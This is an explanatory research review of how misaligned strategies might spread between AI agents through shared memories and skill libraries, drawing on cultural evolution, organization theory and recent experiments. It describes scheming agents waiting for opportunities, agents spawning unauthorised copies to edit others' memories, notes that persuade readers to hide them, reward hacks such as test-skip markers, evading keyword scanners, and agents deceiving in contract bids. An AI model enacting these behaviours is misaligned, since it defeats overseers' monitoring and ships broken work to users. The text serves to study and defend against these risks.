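The 2026 post calls spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, meaning an AI that works against its overseers across most situations. It still describes this as quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were poor at stealth, reliability and long-term planning. The post calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because an agent with such a goal gains extra labour towards it whenever another agent adopts it.

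The post also describes ways for strategies to spread outside shared stores. An agent could start unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, then use them to alter other agents' memory files, their standing instructions or the servers that run the model. Admission checks wouldn't stop an agent that could edit the stored files directly.

The post cites an observed case of spread, the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. The case shows that an odd trait can become common after release by spreading through the internet. It is weak evidence for the argument about long-term aims, because nothing in the post suggests that Grok was trying to recruit later instances.

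Anthropic's main reason for not worrying about such spread from Claude Mythos was that the model couldn't carry out long-term plans without being noticed. The post largely agreed, but expected that to change soon. It also considered two arguments that a company might use next. One is continuity: if earlier models never spread misalignment, a slightly better model in similar settings probably won't either. But better planning, hacking and stealth are what would make spread possible, so a record of weaker models offers limited reassurance.

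The other argument is that early attempts would be clumsy, and overseers would catch them before one succeeded. This assumes that agents don't choose when to act. An agent with a long-term aim can wait for a good opportunity, whereas one that cares only about its current task has less reason to wait. The attempts that overseers see may therefore come mostly from the less dangerous kind of agent.

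The post recommends that Anthropic's reports treat spread between instances as a separate risk pathway, since it doesn't require unauthorised copies, and that their overall assessment discuss whether a model's motivations stay stable after release. Among the other companies, Meta combined the evidence on its Muse Spark model into an overall judgement about loss of control, but its report didn't mention spread.

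### Weak selection, readable text and honest readers

Training has already applied far more pressure of a similar kind to the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model's weights over many attempts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If this training didn't produce a model that seeks power, a collection of text notes probably won't either. The two processes differ, but their results are likely to be correlated, because a model that easily develops long-term schemes when it reads and writes notes would probably have developed them in training too.

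Strategies whose benefits take months also adapt slowly. A store that selects entries every night gets 365 rounds of selection in a year, while one that selects them by their effect on six-month projects would get two. Habits that are rewarded immediately, such as cheating on tests, can improve much faster and will tend to crowd out the slower strategies. There may also be a limit to what text can do to a model whose weights are fixed. It may be very hard to write a note that turns a current model into a schemer, even for someone deliberately searching for one. On this view, shared stores should mostly spread faults that developers already see in training, such as careless work and reward hacking.

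A clean training record is weaker evidence that an agent won't scheme in deployment if the developer worked hard to prevent scheming in training and did nothing comparable afterwards. Deployment also gives an agent more reason to think ahead. The result of a training exercise usually disappears when the exercise ends, but a real project continues, and later instances may improve or ruin it, so an agent that wants its project to succeed has a reason to care how they behave. Someone who believes this can accept that a clean training record lowers the risk and still think the remaining risk is larger than the risk of scheming that arises from training.

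The objection that there may be too few rounds of selection seems strong against selection without intent, which needs many rounds to turn a harmless habit into a dangerous one. It is weaker against deliberate transmission, since one agent could spread a strategy by writing one persuasive note. The doubt about how much text can change a model's behaviour applies to both, but it would be much weaker if agents stored neural activations instead of text.

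Text stores also have practical advantages. People can read and delete entries. The weights haven't changed since release, so emptying the store brings back the model that the developer tested. Redwood Research itself says that because the AI did not start out badly misaligned, the developer can almost always reset it.

A reset only helps if somebody sees a reason to do it, and it throws away useful lessons along with the harmful ones. It also doesn't remove what agents wrote elsewhere while following the old entries. Redwood's essay warns that even readable text might carry misaligned goals in a form that people don't recognise, and that a company restricted to readable memory might fall behind competitors that aren't.

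Agents could help check the notes they read. If a model schemes in 1% of sessions, 99 of every 100 instances that open a bad note would not otherwise be scheming. Any one of them could refuse to follow the note and report it, and one report may be enough to get it removed. This is perhaps the most encouraging reply to the argument when the disposition is rare and the store is widely read, because more readers mean more chances of a report.

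However, the note itself may change the instance that reads it. An instance that finds the argument about AI welfare convincing has a reason to keep quiet about the note. The essay predicts that an AI might stop cooperating with checks around the time the spread becomes large enough for it to notice. Much therefore depends on whether a typical instance objects to such a note or goes along with it.

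### Which premises evidence could settle

That question about readers is the easiest to test, because a researcher can give a note to a fresh agent and watch what it does. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* gives a reason to expect some compliance, since current models readily continue the roles and goals set earlier in a conversation, especially when they believe they wrote the earlier turns. Memory entries often come from other instances of the same model, so a reader may well treat them as its own work. The post recommends that evaluators search for the most effective contaminated files instead of relying on naturally occurring examples. Experiments with shared records and planted skills have begun to measure uptake, mostly of cheats and unsafe procedures, which require less change in the reader than a new long-term aim would.

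Training might make readers more compliant. If a developer rewards agents for carrying out a lead agent's requests, they may learn to trust text from other agents generally, including notes from peers with no authority over them. This is conjecture, and the same training could instead teach agents to check who is entitled to give instructions. Peers do seem to influence agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. It is not yet clear how strongly this reasoning spread.

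The premise that some instances hold long-term aims is also empirical, but it is slow to test because any such instances are rare. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the first models that seemed capable of scheming gave reasons for optimism that nobody had publicly predicted. It also acknowledges contrary evidence, including models that arrive at scheming as an instrumental strategy under pressure.

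The premise that a long-term aim gives a reason to influence later instances is closer to a logical claim than an empirical one. An agent that wants something to happen next year, and knows that other instances will be running by then, has such a reason whether or not it notices. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models act on it, and in the essay's example the AI usually doesn't. Shared text stores already give agents a means of influence, but it is uncertain how future systems will store what they learn and how much of it people will be able to read.

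### Countermeasures

Redwood Research's proposals mostly limit how far one bad entry can spread. A developer can keep several independent stores, run some instances without memory, delete memory at intervals and repeat alignment audits during deployment. It can also track how often agents refer to each entry, and use a copy of the model without access to the shared memory to monitor the others. Such a monitor can't pick up bad ideas from the store, but it may miss a bad action because it lacks context, and it costs more to run. Repeated audits need staff who could be working on the next model. Redwood still expects that audits, a monitor without the shared memory and the AI's help in finding suspicious entries could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. The developer could start before any real case appears, by asking the model to help build artificial memory banks that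 contain misaligned ideas and measuring which ones spread.

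## What research on human copying and organizational routines predicts

People also learn much of what they do from one another, and two fields study how this changes a group over time. Cultural evolution uses mathematics from evolutionary biology to model which ideas and habits become common when people copy each other. Organization theory covers how firms retain what they have learned and why good methods often fail to move between departments. Both lead to predictions about shared skill libraries and memories, but agents differ from people in ways that strengthen some of these predictions and weaken others.

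### Variation, selection and retention

Habits can evolve without anyone planning it if people do things differently (variation), they copy some ways more than others (selection), and the copies are close enough to the originals for the differences to last (retention). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out much of the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which treats culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes.

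A skill library provides all three conditions. Agents find different methods and describe them differently, tests and search tools favour some descriptions, and files preserve the text. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same process with agents that harvest a shared resource that can run out. Variation comes from the rules that agents propose in their own words and from chance in the model's output. Selection comes from a vote and from agents learning how well their peers did. Every agent receives the winning rule for the next round, which provides retention.

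A strategy can also become more common without any selection. In a small store, chance alone can remove one method and leave another, which biologists call drift. Rewriting can also change entries in a consistent direction. If the model that summarises entries tends to leave out warnings, warnings will become rarer even if entries that contain them work just as well. Seeing a strategy spread through a library is therefore not enough to conclude that it spread because it was useful.

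### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Researchers have documented at least 26 strategies that people use to decide when and whom to copy, according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*. The two that matter most for shared stores are copying whoever did best and copying what most others do. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* defines both, along with a baseline in which a learner copies any of the other M − 1 members of the group with equal probability. Copying the best limits the choice to members with the highest score, and copying the majority limits it to members whose behaviour more than half of the others share.

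Suppose a store holds ten records of agents dealing with a stuck build. Seven agents looked for the fault, and their builds passed 60% of the time. Three added a skip marker, and their builds passed 95% of the time. A new agent that copies a record at random has a 30% chance of adopting the skip marker, so the marker's share of the records stays the same on average. An agent that copies the method with the highest pass rate always adopts it. An agent that copies the majority looks for the fault, but it would add the skip marker if seven of the ten records did. Copying the majority therefore keeps a cheat from spreading while it is rare but helps it persist once it is common.

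The stores described earlier use both kinds of signal. SkillClaw selects skills by score, while Skills.sh ranks them by usage, which favours those people already install. A shortcut could become common in a store that selects by score and then remain common in one that ranks by usage, even after someone fixed the test it had beaten.

In practice, the two kinds of copying can be hard to tell apart. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries to 19 public contests that the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Contestants had a week to write code for a hard computing problem. Each entry's code and score became public as soon as it was scored, so the contests resembled a shared skill library with human authors.

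Half of the entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time, and only 3.8% had at least half their lines new. As contestants improved the current leader, the variety of code in each contest shrank. The contestants were mostly copying success, although the result looked like conformity. Miu and colleagues warn that such a group can settle on an inferior approach, because a new idea that doesn't take the lead immediately tends to be neglected. Among entries that took the lead, small changes outnumbered large departures by 16 to 1, but the large departures improved the score about ten times as much on average.

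Copying worked well in these contests. The best solution scored on average 40 times better than the first and combined the work of many people. An average entry contained lines that traced back to 49 original entries, although 90% of entries took their lines directly from five or fewer recent entries. Because the score was the goal, contestants who copied the leader were copying better solutions. In a skill library where agents could raise their scores by cheating on tests, the same habits would spread the cheats just as efficiently.

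### Useless steps that travel with a success

A learner who copies a successful person often doesn't know which of that person's habits caused the success. Boyd and Richerson use the term "indirect bias" for choosing whom to copy by one trait, such as wealth, and then adopting that person's other traits as well. This can be a reasonable way to learn, since copying everything may be faster than working out what caused the success. But a useless or harmful habit can also spread this way because successful people happen to have it.

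The equivalent in a skill library is a skill with four good steps and one bad one. Suppose the good steps raise the pass rate from 40% to 70%, and the bad step turns off a security check that no test covers. The library records a 30-point gain for the whole skill, and the bad step spreads with the rest.

Later editing may not remove an unnecessary step. SkillClaw adopts an edited skill only if it performs better than the old one, so an edit that deletes a step with no effect on scores would tend to be rejected, or accepted only because of noise. This rule prevents needless changes to a working skill, but it also preserves the unnecessary steps already in it. To remove them, somebody would have to test the skill with and without each step and choose the shorter version when the scores are equal.

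### Why copying needs someone to check the world

Even if copying saves effort, a group that copies doesn't necessarily do better than a group in which everyone finds things out for themselves. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* using an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn directly from their environment, which takes effort. Others copy a member of the previous generation, but what they copy may be out of date because the environment sometimes changes.

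Suppose each agent must choose between two settings for a service. The right setting earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. An agent can spend 4 points to test the service, which always reveals the right setting and leaves the agent with 6. Or it can copy the choice of a random agent from the previous round without spending points. Before each round, the service has a 20% chance of being reset, and after a reset both settings are equally likely to be right.

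The first agent to copy does better than the agents that test. It copies someone who tested in the previous round, so it earns 10 points in the 80% of cases without a reset and an average of zero in the rest. That comes to 8 points. But as copying spreads, agents increasingly copy other copiers, and the information gets older. A setting that someone tested n rounds ago is worth 10 × 0.8ⁿ points, which is 6.4 after two rounds and 5.1 after three. If p is the share of agents that copy, Rogers' formula for a copier's average payoff becomes

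10 × 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p).

| Share of agents that copy | A copier's payoff | A tester's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 35% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

As long as copying earns more than testing, more agents will copy. Copying stops spreading when 62.5% of agents copy, because both choices then earn an average of 6 points, the same as before anyone copied. The group would do best with about a third of its members copying, but each tester could then gain by switching, so copying would keep spreading. More agents copy when testing takes more points. If a test took 8 points, about 94% of agents would copy, and everyone would earn an average of 2 points.

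Later models add learners that can both copy and learn on their own. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, such learners evolve and raise the population's average fitness. An agent that loads a skill and checks the result against the actual service is a learner of this kind, while one that reports success without checking is a pure copier.

In Rogers' model, copying becomes less attractive as it spreads, because individuals that copy bad information suffer for it and those that test for themselves regain the advantage. This check may be missing from a shared store. An agent that copies a skip marker doesn't suffer, because its build passes and its task counts as a success. The user is harmed instead, perhaps months later. In the store's records, the cheat works as well for the thousandth agent as for the first. Rogers' prediction therefore applies much more to outdated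 facts, such as an old service address, than to cheats.

### The tournament of learning strategies

Rogers considered only two ways of learning. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reported a tournament with a €10,000 prize, in which 104 submitted strategies competed in a simulated world. Agents could choose among 100 behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try a new behaviour to learn its payoff, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to have offspring with the same strategy.

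To the organisers' surprise, the most successful strategies learned almost entirely by observing others, although observing was often inaccurate and trying something new took no longer. In the first stage, 53% of observations taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. The winning strategy, discountmachine, still did well because it copied. It came last when the organisers changed it to learn only by trying things itself.

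Copying worked in the tournament because agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so an agent that copied a random neighbour was choosing from behaviours that others had already filtered. When the organisers removed this filter, copying did badly. A store that admits only successful trajectories provides a similar filter, which helps to explain why agents in the earlier experiments benefited from sharing even with weaker models. But the filter can't be better than the measure of success it uses. In the tournament that measure was accurate, because an agent's payoff was the actual value of its behaviour in that world.

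Heavy copiers also depended on other agents to discover new behaviours, so the strategies that did best in competition tended to give poor average payoffs when everyone used them. Copying mistakes helped, because an agent that misread its neighbour sometimes picked up a useful behaviour that nobody else was using. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, a later analysis, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found that without such mistakes, more copying went with lower average payoffs (a correlation of −0.30). Software copies files without mistakes, so a shared library may need some agents to work without it to keep improving.

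People may also explore less when they can learn from others' efforts. Economic models predict this, but *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the experimental evidence as mixed.

Rendell and colleagues also distinguished the behaviours a population knows from those it uses. With more copying, the population knew more behaviours and remembered them for longer, but it used fewer of them, and each stayed in use for less time. Public skill marketplaces look somewhat similar, with large catalogues but installations concentrated on about 1% of the skills. This suggests that a harmful method may sit unused in a library for a long time and return to use when a popular skill stops working.

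The winner's treatment of old information could be useful to the designers of stores. If an agent learned a payoff w some i rounds ago, and payoffs change with probability q each round, discountmachine estimated the current payoff as

w(1 − q)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − q)ⁱ),

where m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a method was worth 10 points when someone last checked it, the average is 2, and the chance of change is 10% per round. After seven rounds, the method's expected value is about 5.8. Discountmachine took account of how fast its world was changing, whereas confidence in a cq entry would start to fall after a fixed 90 days.

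### How a routine outlives its reason

Firms keep much of their knowledge in habits that no single employee fully understands. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), called these regular ways of doing things routines and gave them a role like that of genes. A firm retains a skill largely by continuing to use it. As successful firms grow, their routines become more common, so competition selects among routines even if no manager compares them.

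Barbara Levitt and James March argued in their 1988 review *Organizational Learning* that routines survive when employees leave and pass on the lessons of experience without the experience itself. A new employee might learn that large orders need two signatures without learning about the fraud that led to the rule. This saves time because nobody has to live through another fraud to learn the lesson, but employees who don't know the reason for a rule may not notice when that reason no longer applies.

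The same could happen in a shared store. Suppose a test server goes down for a week, and an agent saves a note that says "skip the network tests while the server is down". A later edit shortens this to "skip the network tests". When the server comes back, builds still pass, so no one has a reason to review the note. Agents that follow it never run the tests, so they can't discover that the tests would work again. New agents see that every recent successful build skipped the tests, which makes the instruction look reliable even though it no longer serves a purpose. Anyone who wants to delete it must prove that nothing will break, but no one has to justify keeping it.

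Levitt and March also described superstitious learning, in which people are convinced they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. Suppose a website often fails for a few minutes and then recovers on its own. An agent clears its cache, waits, finds that the site works, and saves "clear the cache" as the solution. If the site recovers within that time in nine cases out of ten, the advice will seem to work 90% of the time, even though clearing the cache has no effect. As more agents use the advice, it will look better established. Only a comparison with agents that waited without clearing the cache would reveal the mistake.

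Another of their concepts is the competency trap, in which a group stays with a worse method because it has become good at it. Suppose an old procedure takes 20 minutes and a new one takes 30 on the first attempt but would take 10 after some practice. A team that compares them once will keep the old one and get even better at it, which will make the new one look worse in the next comparison. The same problem arises when a library is updated by choosing between two versions overnight and the better method needs several rounds of refinement. Choosing this way would also favour shortcuts over proper repairs. A skip marker works the first time an agent uses it, whereas a method for finding faults in a complex program may need many revisions before it helps.

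### Two field studies of transfer

Routines tend to be hard to move, even within one company. Gabriel Szulanski examined why in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), using 271 questionnaire responses about 122 transfers of good practice inside eight companies. He found that problems of knowledge mattered more in failed transfers than unwilling employees, whom managers often blame. The main barriers were recipients' lack of background to use the practice, uncertainty about why it worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units. The responses were people's own accounts, so they may reflect how people explain failure as well as what caused it.

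In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple used costs to measure how knowledge spread among 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. They analysed a year and a half of weekly data. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience and as other stores with the same owner did, but not as stores with different owners did. What a store had learned also faded quickly. The stores weren't assigned to owners at random, so something else that an owner's stores have in common may explain the result, but the pattern fits the idea that methods travel through regular contact.

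A shared store removes many of these barriers. An agent needs no relationship with whoever wrote a skill, and it can follow instructions even if nobody knows why they work. Shared stores are meant to make copying this easy, but when people don't understand a practice, that slows the spread of bad practices as well as good ones. A manager who asks why a step is necessary and gets no answer may refuse to adopt it, while an agent that loads the file will probably receive the step with no explanation and no one to ask.

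The boundary between owners may well survive, because companies control who can read their skill libraries and memories. If so, strategies would spread fastest inside a company, and one company's agents might not pick up another's bad habits. Public marketplaces and commons weaken this boundary, as if the pizza stores of all ten owners had started to share a recipe book. Unlike the knowledge in those stores, stored text doesn't fade unless designers make it.

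### Where agents differ from people

Two teams that install the same skill get exact copies of a file, but an agent that reads an entry and writes a new one interprets what it read. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, argue that this rewriting is closer to reconstruction than to copying, and that the content that survives is what the models tend to rebuild.

In one experiment, AI agents worked in groups of three for 100 cycles, with no memory of earlier cycles except messages and a shared text store. Letters in the stored text changed at random as it aged, and after about 16 cycles the text was gone. Agents could preserve an idea only by reading it and writing it again. Names and invented terms still lasted longer than any single piece of text, which suggests that an idea can outlast the individual files that contain it. The agents had an open instruction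 to explore and play, and they mostly produced stories and imaginary worlds, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether test cheats would survive the same decay.

Exact copying worsens the predicted problem of useless steps. A person who learns a method from a colleague may forget the pointless steps and so improve it by accident, whereas a copied file keeps them all. Rewriting the method can drop pointless steps, but it can also remove the condition that made a step safe.

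Agents also often run on the same model, so their mistakes are likely to be similar, and if one instance accepts a note, most of the others may accept it too. This matters for methods that count agreement, because a crowd's judgement is reliable when its members form their opinions independently. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes how copying makes crowds less reliable by making opinions more alike. If agents at ten organisations run on one model, their ten confirmations of a cq entry may be closer to one independent opinion than to ten. Human reviewers, or agents built on different models, would provide a better check.

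An agent can search thousands of entries in seconds, which no employee could do, but it usually reads only a few. In Jones and Hauert's experiment, the stores grew to an average of about 100 entries in one group of runs and more than 150 in the other, but agents read only about eight different entries per cycle. The search tool therefore largely determines what agents copy, much as copying strategies do for people. If it ranks entries by past scores, all the agents are steered toward copying the most successful entries, and if it ranks them by use, toward copying the most common ones. People in a group rarely all follow the same copying rule, so some of them do something different.

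Several research groups have also found in laboratory experiments that people copy less than they should to earn the most, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* reports a 100-question quiz in which 68 of the 225 participants never copied anyone and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. Those who copied more scored higher when they had information about others' success or prestige. Copying too little lowers people's earnings in experiments, but it also means that many people keep checking for themselves. Agents are not consistently reluctant to copy. Some in earlier experiments never opened the skills they had, but a system that shows an agent an entry before each task makes copying the default.

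Reputation is another human safeguard. In 16 of the 20 quiz groups where participants could see how well others were doing, they copied one person more than ten times. People at work also remember who gave them bad advice and may stop listening to that person. An agent that starts each session afresh can't judge sources this way unless the store records who wrote an entry and what happened to those who followed it.

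The prediction best supported by this comparison is that agents will copy useless and harmful steps along with successful ones, because exact copying and shared models both make this more likely. The predictions that routines will persist after the reasons for them are gone and that agents will converge on fewer methods also seem sound. Transfer problems inside firms are a poorer guide, because most of them arise from human relationships and limited understanding. Rogers' prediction that copying limits itself depends on whether the agents that copy also suffer the harmful consequences, and with reward hacks they generally don't.

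### The comparison with plasmids

Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell, but they can also get them from neighbours. Plasmids, small rings of DNA, move between bacteria and sometimes between species, and they help spread antibiotic resistance. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, compares this with strategies that pass between AI agents through text, code and files. Like the bacteria, the agents need not share an origin. A skill written by an agent built on one company's model can work for an agent built on another's.

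The comparison shows how a strategy can spread while the agents themselves stay the same. It is also another example of useless or harmful traits spreading along with useful ones. A single plasmid can carry genes for resistance to several antibiotics, so using one drug can make resistance to the others more common too.

Antibiotic concentrations too low to stop susceptible bacteria still favour resistant ones. Chassang argues that weak safeguards would similarly teach agents how to get around them, and that the knowledge could then spread through files and prompts. In a skill library, a scanner that rejects entries containing the word "skip" would miss entries that describe the same action in other words. If agents see why an entry was rejected and can try again, they may learn which wording passes. Chassang recommends detecting serious misalignment early, tracking the files a misaligned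 agent has created or used, and blocking other agents' access to them. He also suggests reserving some capable models for monitoring, as doctors reserve some antibiotics, so that widely used agents cannot adapt to them.

Unlike bacteria, agents can plan, so Chassang also compares them to insurgents, who hide within a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on information from the surrounding population, and he proposes training agents to recognise problematic behaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it. A plasmid's genes also work without the bacterium understanding them, whereas an agent has to read a skill and act on it. The agent can refuse to use the skill, which gives overseers an opportunity that doctors don't have.

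### Experiments with populations of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of these ideas on language models. It used a donor game, in which one player can give something up so that another gains. The better-performing half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that the same rules can produce opposite trends in different models.

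Selection may not have caused those trends. A model might write a slightly more generous strategy each time it is asked for a new one, whichever agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two possible causes.

Each population had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts (the model's standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, the agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a new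 one, which received a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The agents had no memory and were not given the payment rules or their own results. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either and was instructed only to vary the text. Any adaptation therefore had to come from which prompts survived or from the rewriting itself.

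To measure the effect of rewriting alone, Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition with no payments. In each round of this condition, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Largest family's share of final agents |
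|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts instructed agents to answer without showing any steps. Accuracy collapsed, although no rule rewarded wrong answers, because the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right. Pilgrim and colleagues call accuracy and token use correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. An editor could not separate these traits by deleting a sentence, as they could with a useless step copied alongside a good one. A library that rewards fast completion could likewise make agents less careful, even if no skill in it recommends carelessness.

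Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing was selected. The neutral rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that the rewriting model tends to produce prompts that encourage more careful work. Selection did have an effect, since final accuracy was significantly higher with it than without it. The increase in token use, however, was not significantly different from that in the neutral condition. The comparison may overstate how much rewriting contributed in the accuracy market, because the neutral populations replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average.

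The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection because it went in the opposite direction to the neutral trend. Descent was also much more concentrated, and in 8 of the 10 runs every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread too.

In the neutral condition, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds. In a population like this, a rare note that promoted an influence-seeking aim without affecting task results would probably disappear by chance. It would become common only if agents copied it on purpose, it was part of a successful skill, or the rewriting model was biased toward it. Its propagation factor, the rate at which its share grows or shrinks with each round of copying, combines all of these effects.

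Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and their agents never read each other's work. A direct test for shared stores would repeat their design with skill libraries. One group of agents would use a library that keeps high-scoring entries, and another would use a library that keeps entries at random, with the same model rewriting the entries in both. If cheats became equally common in both libraries, the cause would be how the model writes skills, and better tests for admitting entries would do little to reduce the cheating.

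Instrumental strategies can also emerge when each agent revises its own instructions, without selection between agents. Pilgrim and colleagues cite *Evolving Deception* (Ying and colleagues, 2026), in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Chassang's experiment allowed both selection and revision. It simulated 100 farms, run by agents that grew barley or hops, traded them to make beer, and decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to spend on expansion. After each round, each agent revised its constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary language. Farms that invested more in expansion were more likely to take over new ones, so the design put farms that were generous to humans at a disadvantage.

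Agents whose constitution only told them to share with humans soon gave way to more selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with selfish partners, and it held up best when they applied this rule strictly only while average sharing remained high. Humans received 4,334 units of beer under that arrangement, compared with about 3,400 to 3,500 under the two stricter ones. Sharing still declined over time in every version. Chassang attributes this partly to there being many ways to change a meaningful principle for the worse and few ways to change it back. The same would apply to the conditions in a skill, since a later agent that never saw a lost condition can't restore it.

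## A mathematical condition for a shared strategy to spread or die out

A strategy's share of the work that agents read grows if its propagation factor is above 1 and shrinks if the factor is below 1. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) derives this factor for coding agents at Meta and Duke University that learn from one another's programs.

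Hu and colleagues run agents in a chain. Before each attempt at a problem, an agent reads some programs that the previous agent wrote for other problems and that passed the automated tests. If its own program passes, the next agent may read it. The tests have loopholes. For example, a program can end the test run early and report success. The researchers count a program as a hack if it contains one of three known tricks, passes these tests and fails a stricter check that the tricks can't fool.

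### One round of copying

The theorem uses four quantities:

- xₜ is the share of hacks among the programs that passed at step t of the chain.
- k is the number of example programs that an agent reads before each attempt.
- θ₁ is the chance that an attempt produces a hack when exactly one of the k examples is a hack.
- u₀ is the chance that an attempt passes without a hack when none of the examples is one.

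Suppose 1% of the passing programs are hacks and each agent reads five. The chance that exactly one of the five is a hack is 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 4.8%. The chance of two or more is only about 0.1%, so it can be ignored. In general, when hacks are rare, an agent sees one with a probability of about kxₜ and then writes one itself with probability θ₁. New hacks therefore make up about kθ₁xₜ of all attempts. Almost all the other attempts follow honest examples, and a fraction u₀ of them pass. The share of hacks among the new passing programs is then

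xₜ₊₁ ≈ kθ₁xₜ / (u₀ + kθ₁xₜ) ≈ R xₜ,  where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

The last step drops kθ₁xₜ from the denominator because it is small compared with u₀. A small share of hacks shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. If R is exactly 1, the outcome depends on the small terms that this calculation dropped.

Hu and colleagues need several assumptions to prove this:

- Agents draw their examples independently and at random from the previous agent's passing programs, with equal chances for each, and can draw the same program twice.
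- An agent's chances of hacking and of passing depend only on how many of its examples are hacks. The mix of tasks, the tests, the order of the examples and the typical content of hacks and honest programs must therefore stay the same along the chain.
- Agents never produce a hack after reading only honest examples.
- Agents sometimes pass without a hack, so u₀ is above zero, and they have some chance of passing however many hacks they read.

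In an invented case with k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.05, R = 5 × 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.625 if agents solve 40% of problems honestly, and R = 2.5 if they solve 10%. Predicting the share once it is no longer small also requires assumptions about how agents respond to several hacks at once. The table's assumptions are that each hack among the examples separately has a 5% chance of leading the agent to cheat, and that attempts without cheating pass at the honest rate.

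| Step | Share of hacks, u₀ = 0.4 | Share of hacks, u₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 39% |
| Long run | 0% | 64% |

A factor below 1 protects a chain only while hacks are rare. Suppose that agents with u₀ = 0.4 cheat 5% of the time after seeing one or two hacks, but 90% of the time when at least three of their five examples are hacks. R is still 0.625. A hack share of 1% dies out, but a share of 50% rises to 69% in the next step, and the tipping point is about 23%. Because these agents copy the majority, someone who plants many copies of a hack at once could establish one that would never have spread from a single case.

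A factor above 1 doesn't guarantee spread either, because a small number of hacks can disappear by chance. When R = 2.5, one hack leads to an average of 2.5 hacks at the next step, but sometimes to none. If the copies arise independently, the standard calculation for such chains gives an 11% chance that a single hack's line of copies eventually dies out when R = 2.5, and a 69% chance when R = 1.2. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for chains in which the share of hacks tends to grow at every step. If each agent makes enough attempts, the share very probably reaches a chosen level and stays above it for a chosen number of steps, even after the agent that started the hacking has left.

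### Hard tasks and honest competition

Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because u₀ is lower. When few honest programs pass, each hack makes up a larger share of what the next agent reads. On easy tasks, agents may copy a hack just as often, but it is one of many solutions and the rest are mostly honest. In the extreme case, correct code can't pass the test at all, as with the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments. Then u₀ is close to zero, and almost any tendency to copy makes R large.

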